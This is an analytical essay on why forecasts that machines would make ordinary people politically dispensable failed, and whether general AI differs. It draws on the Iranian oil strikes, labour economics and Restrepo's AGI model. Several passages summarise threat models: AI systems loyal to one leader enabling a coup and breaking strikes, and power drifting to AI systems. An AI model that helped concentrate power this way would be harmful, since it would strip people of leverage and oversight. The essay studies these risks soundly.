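# Why forecasts that technology would make ordinary people politically dispensable kept failing, and whether general-purpose AI changes the outcome

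## What the forecasts claimed and what rulers need people for

Ordinary people are politically dispensable when a ruler can keep power, revenue and security without the cooperation of most of the population. "Ruler" here means a monarch, a dictator, a junta or the leadership of an elected government. For about a century, writers have predicted that new machines would make people dispensable, first the tank, then the atomic bomb, the computer and the armed drone. Most of these predictions failed or came only partly true. In 2025 several researchers made a similar prediction about artificial intelligence (AI), and added that AI differs from the earlier machines in ways that should change the outcome. Judging that claim requires knowing what rulers have needed people for.

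Being politically dispensable is different from being unemployed, poor or without a vote. An unemployed man pays little tax, but the government can still conscript him in wartime, and in peacetime it still has to worry that he and his neighbours may protest or riot. Peasants under most of the old monarchies were poor and had no vote, yet kings could not do without them because they supplied the army's grain and soldiers. People could also become dispensable while remaining comfortable and keeping the vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this relative disempowerment. In this scenario, labour's share of national income drifts towards zero while people live comfortably on capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income, and elections go on as before. But people have lost the means to punish the state for ignoring them.

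A government may still, out of conviction or habit, be generous to people who are politically dispensable. But if the generosity stops, those people have no leverage, meaning they can't pressure the ruler by withholding work, taxes, information or obedience.

### The premise that rule rests on cooperation

The idea that rulers depend on the ruled is much older than these machines. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, Étienne de La Boétie asked how a million people come to serve one man who has no power except what they give him. His translator Harry Kurz presumes he wrote it in 1548, while Liberty Fund prefers 1552 or 1553. La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anyone else, and that the people themselves supply the eyes that spy on them, the arms that beat them, the revenues he plunders and the sons he leads into battle. He concluded that they could free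 themselves without attacking the tyrant, by resolving "to serve no more."

This remedy is too easy. A tyrant would fall if a million people stopped serving him on the same day, but anyone who stops alone goes to prison, and being willing to stop doesn't solve the problem of coordination. La Boétie gave a better account of how tyranny works later in the essay, where he denied that guards and halberds protect a tyrant. He wrote that five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more profit under the six hundred, with provinces to govern and finances to direct. Below them are a hundred thousand, even millions, tied to the tyrant through the same chain. This qualifies his first claim a good deal, because it means that a ruler needs active help only from a minority, which he buys with a share of the plunder. From everyone else he needs mainly payment and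 submission.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume stated the premise more precisely in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that force is always on the side of the governed because they are many, so governors have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant three beliefs: that the government serves the general advantage, that it has a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. He thought fear and self-interest could strengthen a government but not found one. His reason, which bears directly on robots, was that a tyrant's own body reaches only "a small way", so he frightens people only because others will strike on his behalf. If those others obeyed him only out of fear, there would be nobody to make them afraid. Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like beasts, but had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who kept him in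 power, through their opinion.

Both arguments contain factual assumptions that a machine could in principle make false. Hume assumed that the larger group has more force, and he and La Boétie both assumed that a ruler can act at a distance only through other people.

### Four kinds of dependence

What rulers have needed falls under four heads: work and taxes, administration and information, armed obedience, and abstention from disruption.

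Work and taxes come first because they pay for the rest. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70 per cent, so ordinary people earn or spend most of the money a government might tax. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states' need for workers and taxes, together with their need for motivated soldiers, pushed them towards public schooling and wider political rights. Much else happened over the several centuries this argument covers, but it matters here even if it is only part of the explanation. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine treat the same relation as an investment, in which a state builds schools, courts and roads because productive citizens repay it in tax. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of the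 rich countries of the OECD in 2022.

A ruler also needs people to gather information and carry out orders in places he will never visit. Officials keep the registers, assess taxes and decide cases using their own judgement, which lets them soften an order or quietly ignore it. Rulers need ordinary people to cooperate too. Even tax collection, as Kulveit and colleagues note, relies on widespread voluntary compliance, since no state has the resources to coerce everyone all the time.

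Rulers need police and soldiers to obey them, which is the dependence Hume had in mind with his mamelukes. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, stand aside while somebody else seizes power, or seize it themselves. A government therefore cannot do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits them from, and this gives some protection to people who have never held a weapon.

The last need differs from the others because people meet it by doing nothing. A ruler who wants no work from a city still needs its inhabitants not to block the roads, cut the power lines or revolt. He could in theory eliminate the first three needs and still have this one. Drago and Laine treat it separately, arguing that powerful actors care about people partly for the return they bring and partly because people can affect who stays in power, by voting or by credible threats.

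In practice the four dependences affect one another. Taxes pay the soldiers, officials collect the taxes, and a strike is far more dangerous to a government whose troops will not break it. A machine that removes one dependence may weaken the other three without ending them.

### Six forecasts

Between the two world wars, J. F. C. Fuller in Britain, Hans von Seeckt in Germany and Charles de Gaulle in France argued that a small professional force with tanks and aircraft could defeat a much larger army of conscripts. If they were right, a government would no longer need to arm large numbers of its male citizens, or win their goodwill before doing so.

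In *You and the Atom Bomb* (*Tribune*, 19 October 1945), Orwell proposed a general rule that expensive weapons favour despotism and cheap ones give common people a chance. He thought the bomb was so expensive that it might leave two or three super-states in charge of the world and rob the "exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt".

In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski argued that modern technology gave totalitarian dictatorships a near-complete monopoly of weapons and mass communication. They expected this monopoly, together with a secret police, to leave revolt from below with almost no chance.

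On 22 March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, an American group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The committee wrote that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would allow almost unlimited output with little human cooperation. It also described a permanent jobless class and a breaking link between jobs and incomes.

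Carroll Quigley, a historian at Georgetown University, argued that a society's form of government depends mainly on its weapons. In *The Mythology of American Democracy*, he credited American democracy to "amateur weapons", which by about 1880 were so cheap and easy to use that no minority could make a majority obey. On his theory, expensive weapons that only specialists can handle should bring back minority and authoritarian rule. A table from the foreword to his history of weapons, which the blog Isegoria reproduces, pairs the "army of specialists" with "managerial bureaucracy" from 1935 onwards.

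In 2013 and 2014 the American economist Noah Smith argued that cheap armed drones, once they could operate with little human control, would end the period in which infantry with guns decided who held power. The drones' owners would no longer have to fear the majority or hire people from it to fight.

These claims vary in strength. Orwell qualified his with "may" and made it depend on how hard the bomb was to manufacture. Had it been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought, it might have ended the centralised police state instead. In a 1961 passage, quoted in a chapter republished by the Independent Institute (1983), Quigley hoped that new weapons cheap and simple enough for guerrillas would revive democracy. The 1964 memorandum is only loosely related to these forecasts. Its signatories expected people to become unnecessary to production, but they hoped for a fuller democracy,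 in which a guaranteed income would free citizens to take part in public life.

The forecasts also concern different ways rulers depend on people. Orwell and Quigley disputed Hume's assumption that the larger group has more force. The Ad Hoc Committee was concerned with work, and Friedrich and Brzezinski with the ability to organise a revolt. Even if correct, most of these forecasts would have left rulers dependent on people for much else. An atomic bomb cannot assess a tax or search a house, and a tank army needs factory workers.

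### The argument about AI

The current forecast is broader than the earlier ones because its proponents expect all four dependences to weaken together. Most of the case for it appears in three texts from 2025, each of which covers part of the argument in more depth than the other two.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could become politically dispensable without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps people in its offices and army falls behind a rival that has automated them. Each replacement makes sense on its own. As they accumulate, the state draws its revenue from AI profits instead of wages, software does the work of officials and police, and the government risks less and less by ignoring its citizens. Redistribution would keep people fed, but it would also make them dependent on a state that is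 ceasing to need them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the deliberate route. They write that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. A leader who could fill those posts with AI systems loyal only to him would need few human supporters to seize power. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, since AI systems could replace people who refused to work. He could later replace his accomplices too, and would then no longer depend on the six, six hundred and six thousand supporters La Boétie described.

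In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that income from AI would weaken rulers' incentive to invest in their people, as oil income already lets some governments neglect their people's productivity. They expect AI's effect to be stronger because an oil state still needs human managers and soldiers. They also argue that fear of revolt would not replace the need for workers as a reason to invest in people, since they expect surveillance and autonomous drones to deal with uprisings.

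The three disagree about who ends up in charge. Forethought names a very small group or one person, Drago and Laine name whichever states and companies control the AI, and Kulveit and colleagues think power might pass to AI systems with no human ruler behind them. In each case, most people would be in much the same position, with nothing left to withhold that anyone in power needed.

This argument is based on incentives, and no completed case supports it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the protection people get from being needed is hard to recognise, because nobody has ever seen its absence. Forethought's April 2025 report applies the argument only to AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, far beyond the systems that existed at the time. The case for treating AI differently from the tank or the bomb rests on three features.

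One is generality, the claimed ability of a single AI system to do nearly any cognitive task, including the tasks that earlier automation created for people. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with the pocket calculator, which took over arithmetic, though people still had to choose the calculation and interpret the answer. AI systems increasingly do those tasks as well. If generality holds, displaced workers cannot count on moving into more complicated jobs, because the same system may be able to do those too.

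Copyability means that whoever holds a trained AI system can duplicate it, including its skills and dispositions, for the cost of the computing hardware and running time needed to operate it. A human expert takes years to train, and nobody can copy one. Forethought estimates that if AI systems by 2030 used computation as efficiently as the human brain does, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. For a ruler, the copying of dispositions may matter as much as the number of copies. Copies of a system trained to be loyal would all share that loyalty, whereas a ruler has to win over human staff one by one.

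The third feature is robotics, where the argument is most speculative. Drago and Laine accept that people might go on earning wages for manual work while AI remains confined to computers. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1, but it acknowledges that robots able to match people at every task still require significant technical progress. Software cannot do physical work by itself, so without such robots even a ruler with very capable software would still need people to make repairs and serve as soldiers.

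## How labour-saving machines created new workers whom rulers could not do without

The self-regulating machines described in "The Triple Revolution" in 1964 spread through industry, but people still had to run, fuel and repair them. A strike by a few hundred of these workers could sometimes harm a government more than a strike by thousands of the workers they had replaced.

The process usually starts when a machine takes over a job that many people did by hand. Output grows, and factories, towns and ministries come to rely on it. The hand workers find other jobs or grow old, so nobody can quickly go back to the old method. By then the supply depends on the people who keep the machine going. They have hold-up power, meaning they can stop an entire system by withdrawing their work, and nobody can replace them quickly.

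### The arithmetic of a stoppage

A rough measure of hold-up power is the amount of output a ruler would lose before he could get production going again:

lost output = s × T

Here s is the share of total output that the group can stop, and T is the number of days the ruler needs to replace its members. The result is in days of total output.

Suppose a country has 10,000 hand weavers who each make the same amount of cloth. If 100 of them walk out, s is 0.01. If it takes 20 days to find and train substitutes, the country loses 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 days' cloth. Now suppose power looms make 80 per cent of the cloth, and a single power station drives them all. The station has 100 operators, who would take 60 days to replace. If they walk out, the country loses 0.8 × 60 = 48 days' cloth, 240 times as much.

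The formula also shows how the ruler could reduce his loss. If he built a second power station with its own staff and connected half the looms to it, a walkout at one station would lose him 24 days' cloth instead of 48. Alternatively, army engineers who could take over within five days would cut the loss to four days' cloth. He could also stockpile cloth, or wait for the strikers to run out of money and return to work before he had replaced any of them.

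The 10,000 weavers also had leverage before the looms came. If they had all struck together, they could have stopped the country's entire cloth supply, and the ruler would have had nobody to hire in their place. But they were scattered across villages, which made it hard to act at once, a coordination problem that La Boétie passed over. The power station gave the leverage to 100 people, who could use it far more easily, and the weavers who lost their work to the looms could no longer stop any cloth production.

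### Why automated plants still needed skilled operators

If anyone could run an automated plant after a morning's instruction, T would be close to zero and the operators would have no hold-up power. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the operator's contribution more important. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. In a process plant, such as a chemical works, this mostly means watching for faults and taking over when there is one.

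Monitoring an automated plant and taking over when it fails are both harder than they sound. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skill also fades without practice, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the plant fails. He then needs more skill than usual, because the normal actions may not work. He also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators who controlled plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Written procedures cannot replace this skill and knowledge, because they cannot cover every fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

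She was writing about reliability, so applying this to strikes is an inference, though a fairly direct one. If a government sends soldiers into a control room, they will have neither the practice nor the knowledge of how the plant has recently behaved. If the plant can shut itself down safely, the soldiers won't cause an explosion, but the government still loses the output. The staff needn't be large for this to hold, since a plant may depend completely on ten very good operators.

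### The Iranian oil strikes of 1978–79

Oil exports gave the government of Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi an income that did not depend on taxing its people's work, but it still needed the workers who produced the oil. In *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, the historian Peyman Jafari puts production before the strikes at five to six million barrels a day. The industry employed about 2.3 per cent of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 4.5 per cent including subcontractors' employees. That comes to roughly 81,000 and 159,000 people.

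The Shah had already survived months of protest. Mass demonstrations began in January 1978, ebbed in June and returned in August. On 8 September soldiers opened fire on demonstrators in Tehran's Zhaleh Square and killed 79 people, according to Jafari's dissertation, *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (2018). Later that month the US Defense Intelligence Agency still expected the Shah to stay in power for another ten years.

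The first oil strike began at the Tehran refinery on the day of the shootings and spread to other refineries and the southern oilfields. Officials made concessions, and by early October the strikes had subsided. A second wave started on 16 October with a sit-in at the Abadan refinery, and this time the strikers were better organised. Manual workers at Abadan formed a committee of 13, while office staff in Ahwaz elected 60 representatives by signing under the candidates' names on a list on the wall. By late October the strikers were demanding an end to martial law, the release of political prisoners and the dissolution of the secret police.

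A contemporary Time article, *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*, reported that 37,000 refinery workers had cut production from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, costing the government about $60 million a day, or roughly $1,600 per striker. The Harvard Crimson (1978) put the loss from a fifteen-day strike in November at more than $1 billion, which is roughly consistent with Time's daily figure.

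The strikes faded in late November and resumed in early December, after the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini called a general strike. The oil workers now demanded that the Shah leave. At two oilfields, troops forced men to work at bayonet point, but by mid-December those men had gone on strike too. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 oil workers resigned. On 26 December, a phone tap recorded the Shah telling a former prime minister, "We are melting away."

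By early January 1979 Iran was producing only about a quarter of the 960,000 barrels of oil a day it needed for its own use in winter. That was around 4 per cent of average output before the October stoppages, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Iranian Oil Crisis* puts at 6.05 million barrels a day. In the formula, s had reached about 0.96. Neither soldiers nor dismissals had restored production, and the army and the ministries ran short of fuel.

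Khomeini feared that the Shah could use the fuel shortage to justify a crackdown. On 29 December he asked Mehdi Bazargan, the leader of a religious-liberal party, to head a committee that would persuade some of the strikers to produce oil for domestic use. By late January the committee was supervising almost the whole industry and even issuing export permits. In a second article, *Centrality of class independence*, Jafari argues that Khomeini's Council of the Islamic Revolution could not have acted as a rival government without this control over oil. An insurrection on 10 and 11 February ended the monarchy, and the strikes officially ended on 17 February.

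It is hard to say how much of this the oil workers caused. Jafari bases his case for their importance on secret-police reports, strikers' statements, newspapers and interviews with 20 oil workers. The order of events supports him, since the Shah held on through the demonstrations and lost control once the strikes spread. But other workers were striking too. A walkout by 11,000 Iran Air employees, for example, grounded all 162 of the airline's daily flights. Without the large crowds in the streets, the government might also have found it easier to isolate the oilfields. Iran is not a typical case either. Jafari compares it with oil strikes in Baku, Mexico and Iraq, and knows of no other revolution in which oil strikes did as much to determine the outcome.

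The strikers did not take power, either. They had no national organisation to coordinate the strikes, which helped Khomeini's committee to take over. After the revolution, workers' councils in the industry clashed with the new managers, and the new government suppressed the councils. But the government still faced the same difficulty as the Shah. MERIP (1980), a journal on Middle Eastern politics, reported continuing labour unrest and oil output of no more than 2 million barrels a day, perhaps less than one million.

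### Coal gave leverage to many and oil to few

The number of people who hold such a position matters as much as what they can stop. Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon democracy* (2009) compares coal and oil in these terms. In the late nineteenth century, coal travelled from a few regions along narrow rail and canal routes to cities that could not do without it. Very large numbers of people had to work at the main junctions of these routes. Underground, miners worked in pairs with little supervision, deciding where to cut and how much rock to leave standing, and they fought to keep this independence.

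Between 1881 and 1905 American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. In Germany, coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labour reforms. In March 1890 a strike in England and Wales involved 260,000 men, women and children and left the big manufacturers of the north about to run out of coal. Railwaymen and dockers could join in, and in Britain the miners formed a "triple alliance" with them. Mitchell argues that the threat from this movement helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage, though many of the strikes failed and the vote widened for other reasons as well.

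Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, so its workers stay above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumping stations replaced railwaymen, and ships that burned oil needed no stokers. In Lebanon, a deputy minister complained that one cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the port's entire oil terminal and refinery. Tankers also made any single group of oil workers less important to buyers. Coal usually moved through one main channel, which a strike could block, but a tanker could divert to another port if a strike closed the first.

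Small groups of oil workers still occupied important positions. During an uprising in Iraq in 1948, strikers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to the other stations on the pipeline. After two weeks, the company surrounded the site with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the strikers' food. They set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah three days later. The company could not have surrounded 260,000 miners in this way.

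*Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) argues that the scale of the strikes in Iran calls into question Mitchell's claim that the physical properties of oil hold back mobilisation. I think the two accounts are compatible because the strikes affected importing countries and the Shah differently. Importing countries could look for oil elsewhere, even if they paid more for it. The Shah's treasury could not sell another country's oil, so s was far higher for him than for his customers.

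Governments and companies can also choose technology with strikes in mind. After the Second World War, American planners diverted steel and Marshall Plan money to a pipeline for Middle Eastern oil, which they justified partly as a way to weaken Europe's coal miners. *Working for Oil* (Atabaki, Bini and Ehsani, 2018) describes the same process happening later within the oil industry, where new technology and contracting have left fewer workers, many of them temporary and outside unions. Strikes have continued, and in 2021 more than 60,000 Iranian oil workers walked out over pay and contracts, even though the industry by then relied on many contractors (Simon Pirani, *Iran oil workers' strike*, 2021).

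### New work for everyone else

Most people have never worked in a mine, a refinery or a control room. If rulers still needed them after machines arrived, it was mainly because they went on earning wages, which a state could tax. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) explains how people can keep earning wages despite automation. Automation displaces workers by moving some of their tasks to machines. New tasks that people do better than machines then reinstate labour, raising both the demand for workers and their share of income.

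A simplified example shows how many new tasks it takes to restore people's share of the work. Suppose production consists of 100 equally valuable tasks, of which people do 60. If machines take over 10 of them, people are left with 50. If 10 new tasks then appear for people, they do 60 out of 110, or about 55 per cent. It takes 25 new tasks to bring their share back to 60 per cent.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured new work in the United States using the index with which the Census Bureau classifies people's descriptions of their jobs. The index has about 35,000 job titles. When census staff keep meeting a title that fits none of them, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers compared successive editions to find new titles and removed those that only reworded existing ones. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial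 intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

An estimated 60 per cent, roughly, of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940, including 74 per cent of professionals and 46 per cent of production workers. The Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so the method relies on the share of titles that are new. If 40 of the 100 titles within an occupation are new, it assigns 40 per cent of the occupation's workers to new work. In the complete 1940 census, occupations with more new titles did have more people in them, but less than proportionally, so the method may overstate new work where new titles are most common.

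This is strong evidence against the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, which machines use up. It is weaker evidence that labour-saving machines create the jobs that replace the ones they destroy. Autor and colleagues also compared the text of US patents issued from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, as an automatic mail-processing machine does for postal workers, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, as a method for strengthening fingernails does for nail technicians. Augmentation patents predicted where new job titles would appear, while automation patents did not and reduced employment in the occupations they affected. New titles also appeared faster where an ageing or growing population wanted more of a service, and more slowly where Chinese imports cut demand.

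Reinstatement therefore depends on other inventions and on what people want to buy, and neither necessarily keeps pace with automation. The balance appears to have worsened before the recent advances in AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slow employment growth over the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement. Autor and colleagues find that automation has eroded employment more strongly since 1980, while the benefits of augmentation have not grown, but they warn that their measures are too rough to settle the matter.

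A new job also does not necessarily give a worker hold-up power. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices. Since then, new work for people without a college education has shifted towards low-paid personal and health services. A government would notice if it lost the taxes of millions of workers such as nail technicians, but a strike by nail technicians could not stop the trains or leave the government without revenue.

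The historical record therefore supports two separate claims. Machines gave some small groups the power to stop whole systems, and new work kept most people employed and taxable. The first claim applies only to a small minority. New work makes rulers depend on most people only as long as people remain better than machines at the new tasks, which AI's claimed generality puts in doubt. Even together, the two claims do not show that machines keep making the population as a whole indispensable.

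A small group's leverage protects other people only if the group uses it for them, and a ruler has good reason to make a separate deal with that group. When the strikes were costing Iran $60 million a day, the government could have paid each of its roughly 81,000 oil workers an extra $100 a day for less than a seventh of that. Concessions quietened the first strikes but stopped working once the oil workers shared the wider movement's demands, because no pay rise could satisfy people who wanted the Shah gone.

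## Whether general-purpose AI leaves any essential work to people

A power loom could weave, but it could not keep accounts, repair engines or nurse the sick, so people who lost weaving work could move to jobs like these. Earlier machines were all narrow in this way. A general AI system might also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to, in which case automation would eliminate work without creating any new work for people.

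To break the old pattern, AI has to do most new tasks more cheaply than people can, and do so before people settle into them. It does not have to outperform everyone at everything. In the earlier example, people kept 50 of 100 tasks and needed 25 new ones to get back to 60 per cent. If AI took 20 of those 25, people would do 55 tasks out of 125, or 44 per cent.

People who do a smaller share of the work do not necessarily have less leverage, as the power station example showed. The harder question is whether any of the tasks left to people would be essential to the rest of the economy.

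### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what would happen to wages and growth if AI could do all economically valuable work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He assumes that somebody discovers how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute (computing hardware and running time), including physical work through machines that computers control. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the world's supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

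In his model, the amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human work on the task, Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 1,000, then 5,000 units of compute do the work of five people. While nobody knows how to automate a task, α is infinite and only people can do it.

Restrepo then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, policing and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising without limit. As examples, he suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

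His first result is that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep working alongside it. Suppose only people produced energy, and their number stayed fixed while compute expanded the output of everything else. Energy would become scarcer relative to other goods, and its price would rise until producing it with compute was worth the cost.

Restrepo argues that AI would not specialise in some bottleneck tasks and leave the rest to people, because a growing economy would then have a fixed supply of something it needs more and more of. This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which two countries gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But even in Ricardo's theory, a large enough country makes both goods itself.

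Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute that she saves. Leaving supplementary work aside, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total compute, H is all human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Economists call this linear in compute and labour: each adds to output separately, and neither needs the other. Supplementary work adds a further amount, which is always less than the compute needed to replace it could have produced.

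A person who works alongside AI earns A times the compute needed to replace her, because an employer would use compute instead if she cost more. Supplementary workers earn less than that, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too. Labour's share of income is therefore at most H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

The end state may be far away. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. If replacing a person took 10¹⁶ operations a second, replacing eight billion people would take about 80,000 times today's computing capacity. But better algorithms could greatly reduce that requirement, and his long-run estimate for total computing capacity, 10⁵⁴, would make the combined capacity of all human brains negligible.

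### An example with 100 workers

Suppose an economy of 100 people needs two tasks, design and assembly, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of each. At first AI can only design, so everyone assembles. Later AI learns to assemble too, and one unit of compute can replace one person at either task.

| Units of compute | Output while only people can assemble | Output once AI can do both | Labour's share once AI can do both |
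|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 300 | 500 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 995 | 5,000 | 1% |

As long as only people can assemble, they earn half of all income, so each worker's wage rises from 0.5 to about 5 as compute grows. If they all walk out, output falls to zero.

Once AI can do both tasks, the wage is 0.5 in every row. If all 100 people strike in the largest economy, output falls by 1 per cent, from 5,000 to 4,950. In the formula for hold-up power, lost output = s × T, the share of output that a general strike could stop, s, now equals labour's share of income. Before AI could assemble, s was 100 per cent, although labour's share was only 50 per cent.

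### Jobs without leverage

Restrepo's model concerns income, not political power, but he remarks that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed." The political consequence is an inference from his model. People could keep their jobs, and even earn good wages, while losing the ability to stop anything a ruler needs. A government would also have less reason to worry about their taxes. In the last row of the table, a 30 per cent tax on wages would raise 0.3 per cent of output, so the government would tax the owners of compute instead.

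People's leverage could disappear suddenly. In the example, the assemblers could stop the whole economy until AI learned to assemble, and by then their wages had risen tenfold. Restrepo likewise expects large temporary pay premiums for people whose tasks AI cannot yet do. High wages and successful strikes would therefore be poor evidence that workers' leverage would last, because both could peak just before it disappeared.

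Work that is unimportant for growth may still matter to a ruler. Restrepo lists judicial work as possibly supplementary, for example, but a president who needs a court's approval depends on its judges, however little they add to output. That dependence comes from law and custom, and a ruler with enough other support could ignore the court.

### Objections to the model

Replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that compute cannot replace an athlete, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. They also note that as people get richer, they spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment, among other things. If customers insisted on human teachers and performers, labour's share of income might hold up better than Restrepo expects. But the three economists concede that growth does not require AI to do every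 task, only enough tasks for output to keep expanding. A preference for human workers could therefore save many jobs without giving the people in them much leverage from threatening to withhold their work.

Thompson and colleagues have more serious doubts about workers' pay. Restrepo argues that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as in an economy without AI, since workers could always withdraw to an AI-free zone and produce as they did before. Thompson and colleagues reply that this comparison is little help in predicting how wages would change between today's partial automation and full automation. The example of the 100 workers supports them. With 9,900 units of compute, output rises fivefold when AI learns to assemble, but the wage falls from about 5 to 0.5. They also warn that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work contributes, whereas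 Restrepo's wage formula assumes that workers receive the full amount.

His second premise, that compute grows without limit, is also open to doubt. Thompson and colleagues show that the performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4 per cent a year in 2015–2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits, and materials such as rare earths could run short. But better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. If compute stopped growing, labour's share would stop falling.

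*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) argues that physical work could keep labour's share above zero permanently. Moravec's paradox is that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, take far more computation than logic or mathematics. Restrepo's α already differs from task to task, although Bara presents his model as relaxing an assumption that all tasks are equally hard to automate. His model differs from Restrepo's by letting α be infinite for at least one physical bottleneck, or by limiting compute. With an infinite α, labour's share settles at the weight of physical work in production, just as the assemblers kept half of all income while AI could only design.

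If replacing physical work takes a very large but finite amount of compute, the end state is the same but arrives later. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If compute doubled every year instead, AI would take over physical work after about 27 years. These dates depend almost entirely on the numbers he assumes. It is also hard to defend the assumption that replacing physical work would take infinite compute, since a human body does that work on three meals a day. Still, a delay of several decades would matter a great deal to the people living through it.

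It is less clear how much leverage physical workers would have in those decades. Their hold-up power also depends on T, the time a ruler needs to replace them, and AI could shorten T even where it cannot do the work. For example, a ruler could replace an experienced mechanic sooner if an AI system could guide an untrained soldier through a repair.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect a different bottleneck, people's capacity to check AI's work. Producing work with AI costs less as compute gets cheaper, but checking it still takes human time and experience, so the people who can do it become scarce and valuable. But they don't expect this position to be stable. Firms that automate junior jobs train fewer future experts, and the experts they do have turn their knowledge into training data. Competition also rewards firms that skip the checking. A ruler could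 skip it too, accepting more mistakes in order to need fewer people.

### What AI systems could do by November 2026

The most widely cited measure of general ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It gives people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long it takes a person. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

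The same update found that models were weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming or mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but it cannot check judgement in the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent acceleration, which is concentrated in programming and mathematics, may not extend to work that is harder to check.

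Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that longer tasks get steadily harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

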